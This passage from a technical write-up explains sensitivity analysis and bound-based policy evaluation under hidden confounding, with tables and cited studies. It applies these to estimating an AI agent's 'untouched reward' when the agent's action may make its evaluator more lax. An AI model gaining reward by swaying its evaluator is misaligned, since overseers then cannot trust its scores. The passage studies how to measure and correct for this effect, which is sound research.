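| Sepsis | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1660 | −85 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.36 | 0.31 | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft | 0.19 | 0.18 | −99 | −221 |

The robust policy maximises this measure, so it was bound to do at least as well on it, and only the size of its advantage is informative. However, in the less predictable GridWorld it often just repeated the recorded path because it couldn't guarantee anything better, and after one disastrous Sepsis path the Gumbel-max policy did better on average. The width of the ranges depends much more on predictability than on the assumptions, which narrow them surprisingly little.

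Designers could adapt this approach to the untouched reward by treating an actual episode as the recorded path and the safe policy as the alternative. They would compute the range of evaluator states the safe policy might have led to, then use those states to score the agent's actual work. But Lally and colleagues assume known transition probabilities and no hidden confounders, and an unrecorded trait of the rater would violate the second assumption.

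### Limiting how strong a hidden cause can be

If a hidden cause influenced the agent's choices in the logs, even the average reward of a single policy may be unidentifiable. Without any limit on that influence, the range of possible values is typically too wide to be useful, according to *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022). In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst assumes a limit, calculates the range, and then relaxes the limit to see how the range grows.

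The usual version is the marginal sensitivity model. Let e(a,x) be the probability that the agent takes action a given the recorded facts x, and let e(a,x,u) be the probability given both x and the hidden cause u. The model assumes that the odds of the action, e/(1 − e), computed from these two probabilities differ by a factor of at most Γ. When Γ = 1, the hidden cause does not affect the choice.

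For example, suppose an agent took the safe action in half its logged episodes and earned 0.60 on average in those. At Γ = 2, knowing the hidden cause could move the probability of the safe action from one half to anywhere between one third and two thirds. The tight ranges for the safe policy's average reward are as follows.

| Γ | Range |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 to 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.45 to 0.70 |
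| 4 | 0.38 to 0.75 |
| No limit | 0.30 to 0.80 |

Someone has to choose Γ. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) leaves the choice to the policymaker's prior beliefs, but suggests calibrating Γ where another method gives credible bounds. Here, a trial that found an average of 0.52 would show that Γ is at least 1.4. The designers could then use 1.4 as a starting point for similar tasks where they can't run a trial.

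Developers of a software agent can often keep Γ at 1 by logging everything the agent saw and the probability of each action. Doctors can't do this, which is why most of the literature concerns medicine. But the untouched reward may not be identifiable even when Γ is 1. Randomizing the action makes Γ exactly 1, yet the range of 0.6 to 0.8 remains because the link between S₁ and Θ₀ is still unknown. Designers could limit that link instead. If they believe that the evaluator would have been lax between half and twice as often in episodes where the candidate action succeeds as in those where it fails, the range shrinks to between 0.65 and 0.71.

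### Why confounding gets worse with every step

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows how quickly a weak hidden cause can mislead. In its example, the reward is a hidden coin flip, 0 or 1, that no action affects. At every step, the agent is slightly more likely to take A=1 if the coin is 1. The parameter Γ limits the ratio between the odds of taking an action under one value of the hidden cause and the odds under another. At Γ = 2, the agent takes A=1 with probability 0.59 when the coin is 1 and 0.41 when it is 0.

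Always taking A=1 would earn 0.5. But in the logs, episodes with an unbroken run of A=1 come mostly from coins that were 1, and standard off-policy evaluation, even with unlimited data, gives these estimates:

| Γ | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

A valid range has to reach from these estimates back to 0.5, so after ten steps even weak confounding makes it very wide.

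More can be said if the hidden cause affects only one decision. Namkoong and colleagues give the example of sepsis, where a doctor's first choice about antibiotics may depend on unrecorded illnesses while later treatment follows a protocol. In a simulation with Γ = 5, they compared a policy that starts with antibiotics to one that doesn't. Their method ranked the policies correctly for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, where the ranges began to overlap. A cruder method, which multiplies or divides every reward by Γ, could no longer rank the policies once the assumed Γ reached 1.75.

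Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, derive sharp ranges for processes that never end. They can use a linear program to check whether a candidate solution is allowed, but finding the ends of the range is a difficult optimization problem that they solve only approximately.

### Choosing an action from a range

A range is often enough to make a decision. In the running example, the safe action earns 0.52 and the untouched reward of the candidate action, A=1, is between 0.6 and 0.8, so A=1 is better by 0.08 to 0.28, however S₁ and Θ₀ are related. Sampling error needn't change this decision. With 2,400 trial episodes for each action, the margins of error are about 0.02. A=1 is still better if its lower bound drops to 0.58 and the safe action's reward rises to 0.54.

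Suppose a third action has a known untouched reward of 0.66. A designer who chooses by the worst case will prefer it to A=1, whose reward could be as low as 0.6. A designer who wants to limit the possible loss from a wrong choice will prefer A=1, because it could be at most 0.06 worse but up to 0.14 better. Neither rule follows from the data. But choosing by the best case looks hard to defend, because in the coin example that rule would assign A=1 an untouched reward of 1.0 although half of its programs fail.

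*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) trains policies to do well in the worst case allowed by the marginal sensitivity model. It derives a formula for the sharp bound, so training doesn't need an inner search for the worst hidden cause. The table shows how much this method and two others outperformed random choice in simulations, where the robust methods used the true Γ.

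| Method | Γ = 2 | Γ = 8 | Γ = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust, ignoring hidden causes | 1.30 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Earlier worst-case method | 1.21 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Hess and colleagues | 1.12 | 0.66 | 0.30 |

Cautious methods do slightly worse than less cautious ones when confounding is weak, and better when it is strong. The earlier method reverted to its baseline policy as the assumed Γ grew, but the new method still beat the doubly robust method when Hess and colleagues set Γ far too high.

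They also bound the improvement over an existing policy, so a designer can choose to switch only when the new policy is better even in the worst case, after allowing for sampling error. This bound compares the new policy's worst case with the old policy's best case, so it is too strict when the two mostly choose the same actions, and it wouldn't show that a policy is as good as itself.

For the same reason, two actions with overlapping ranges may still have a clear order. Suppose another action does everything the candidate action does and adds a repair step that can only turn failures into successes, raising the success rate to 0.65. Its range, 0.65 to 0.85, overlaps the candidate's range of 0.6 to 0.8, but it is at least as good in every possible model. The designers should therefore calculate the range of the difference between the two actions. If that range includes both gains and losses,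 they can leave the actions unranked, for example by excluding the pair from the comparisons that train a reward model.

Sometimes it is better to decide separately for different groups than to make one decision for everyone. Raghavan and Bareinboim simulated a program that offers counselling to people with an addiction. The average benefit across everyone was between −1.3 and 1.6, so it was unclear whether to offer counselling. The benefit was between 5.7 and 11.6 for people who would not otherwise have received counselling, and between −2.5 and −0.1 for those who would have. The best policy was therefore to reverse the usual assignment. They used counterfactual data, but because there were only two actions, logs and an ordinary trial would have given the same ranges.

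The remaining option is to collect more information, which is worthwhile only if it could change the choice. It couldn't change the choice between the candidate action and the safe one, but it could change the choice between the candidate action and an alternative known to earn 0.7, where choosing correctly could gain up to 0.1 per episode. Recording the type of task might be the easiest step, since in the earlier example it lowers the top of the range to 0.7 and so shows that the alternative is at least as good. Otherwise, the designers could estimate the untouched reward to within 0.02 by running 2,400 episodes in which the task receives A=1 and the evaluator receives A=0. They can't run that experiment when both effects pass through the same draft, so they would have to decide with the range they have or change how the agent works.
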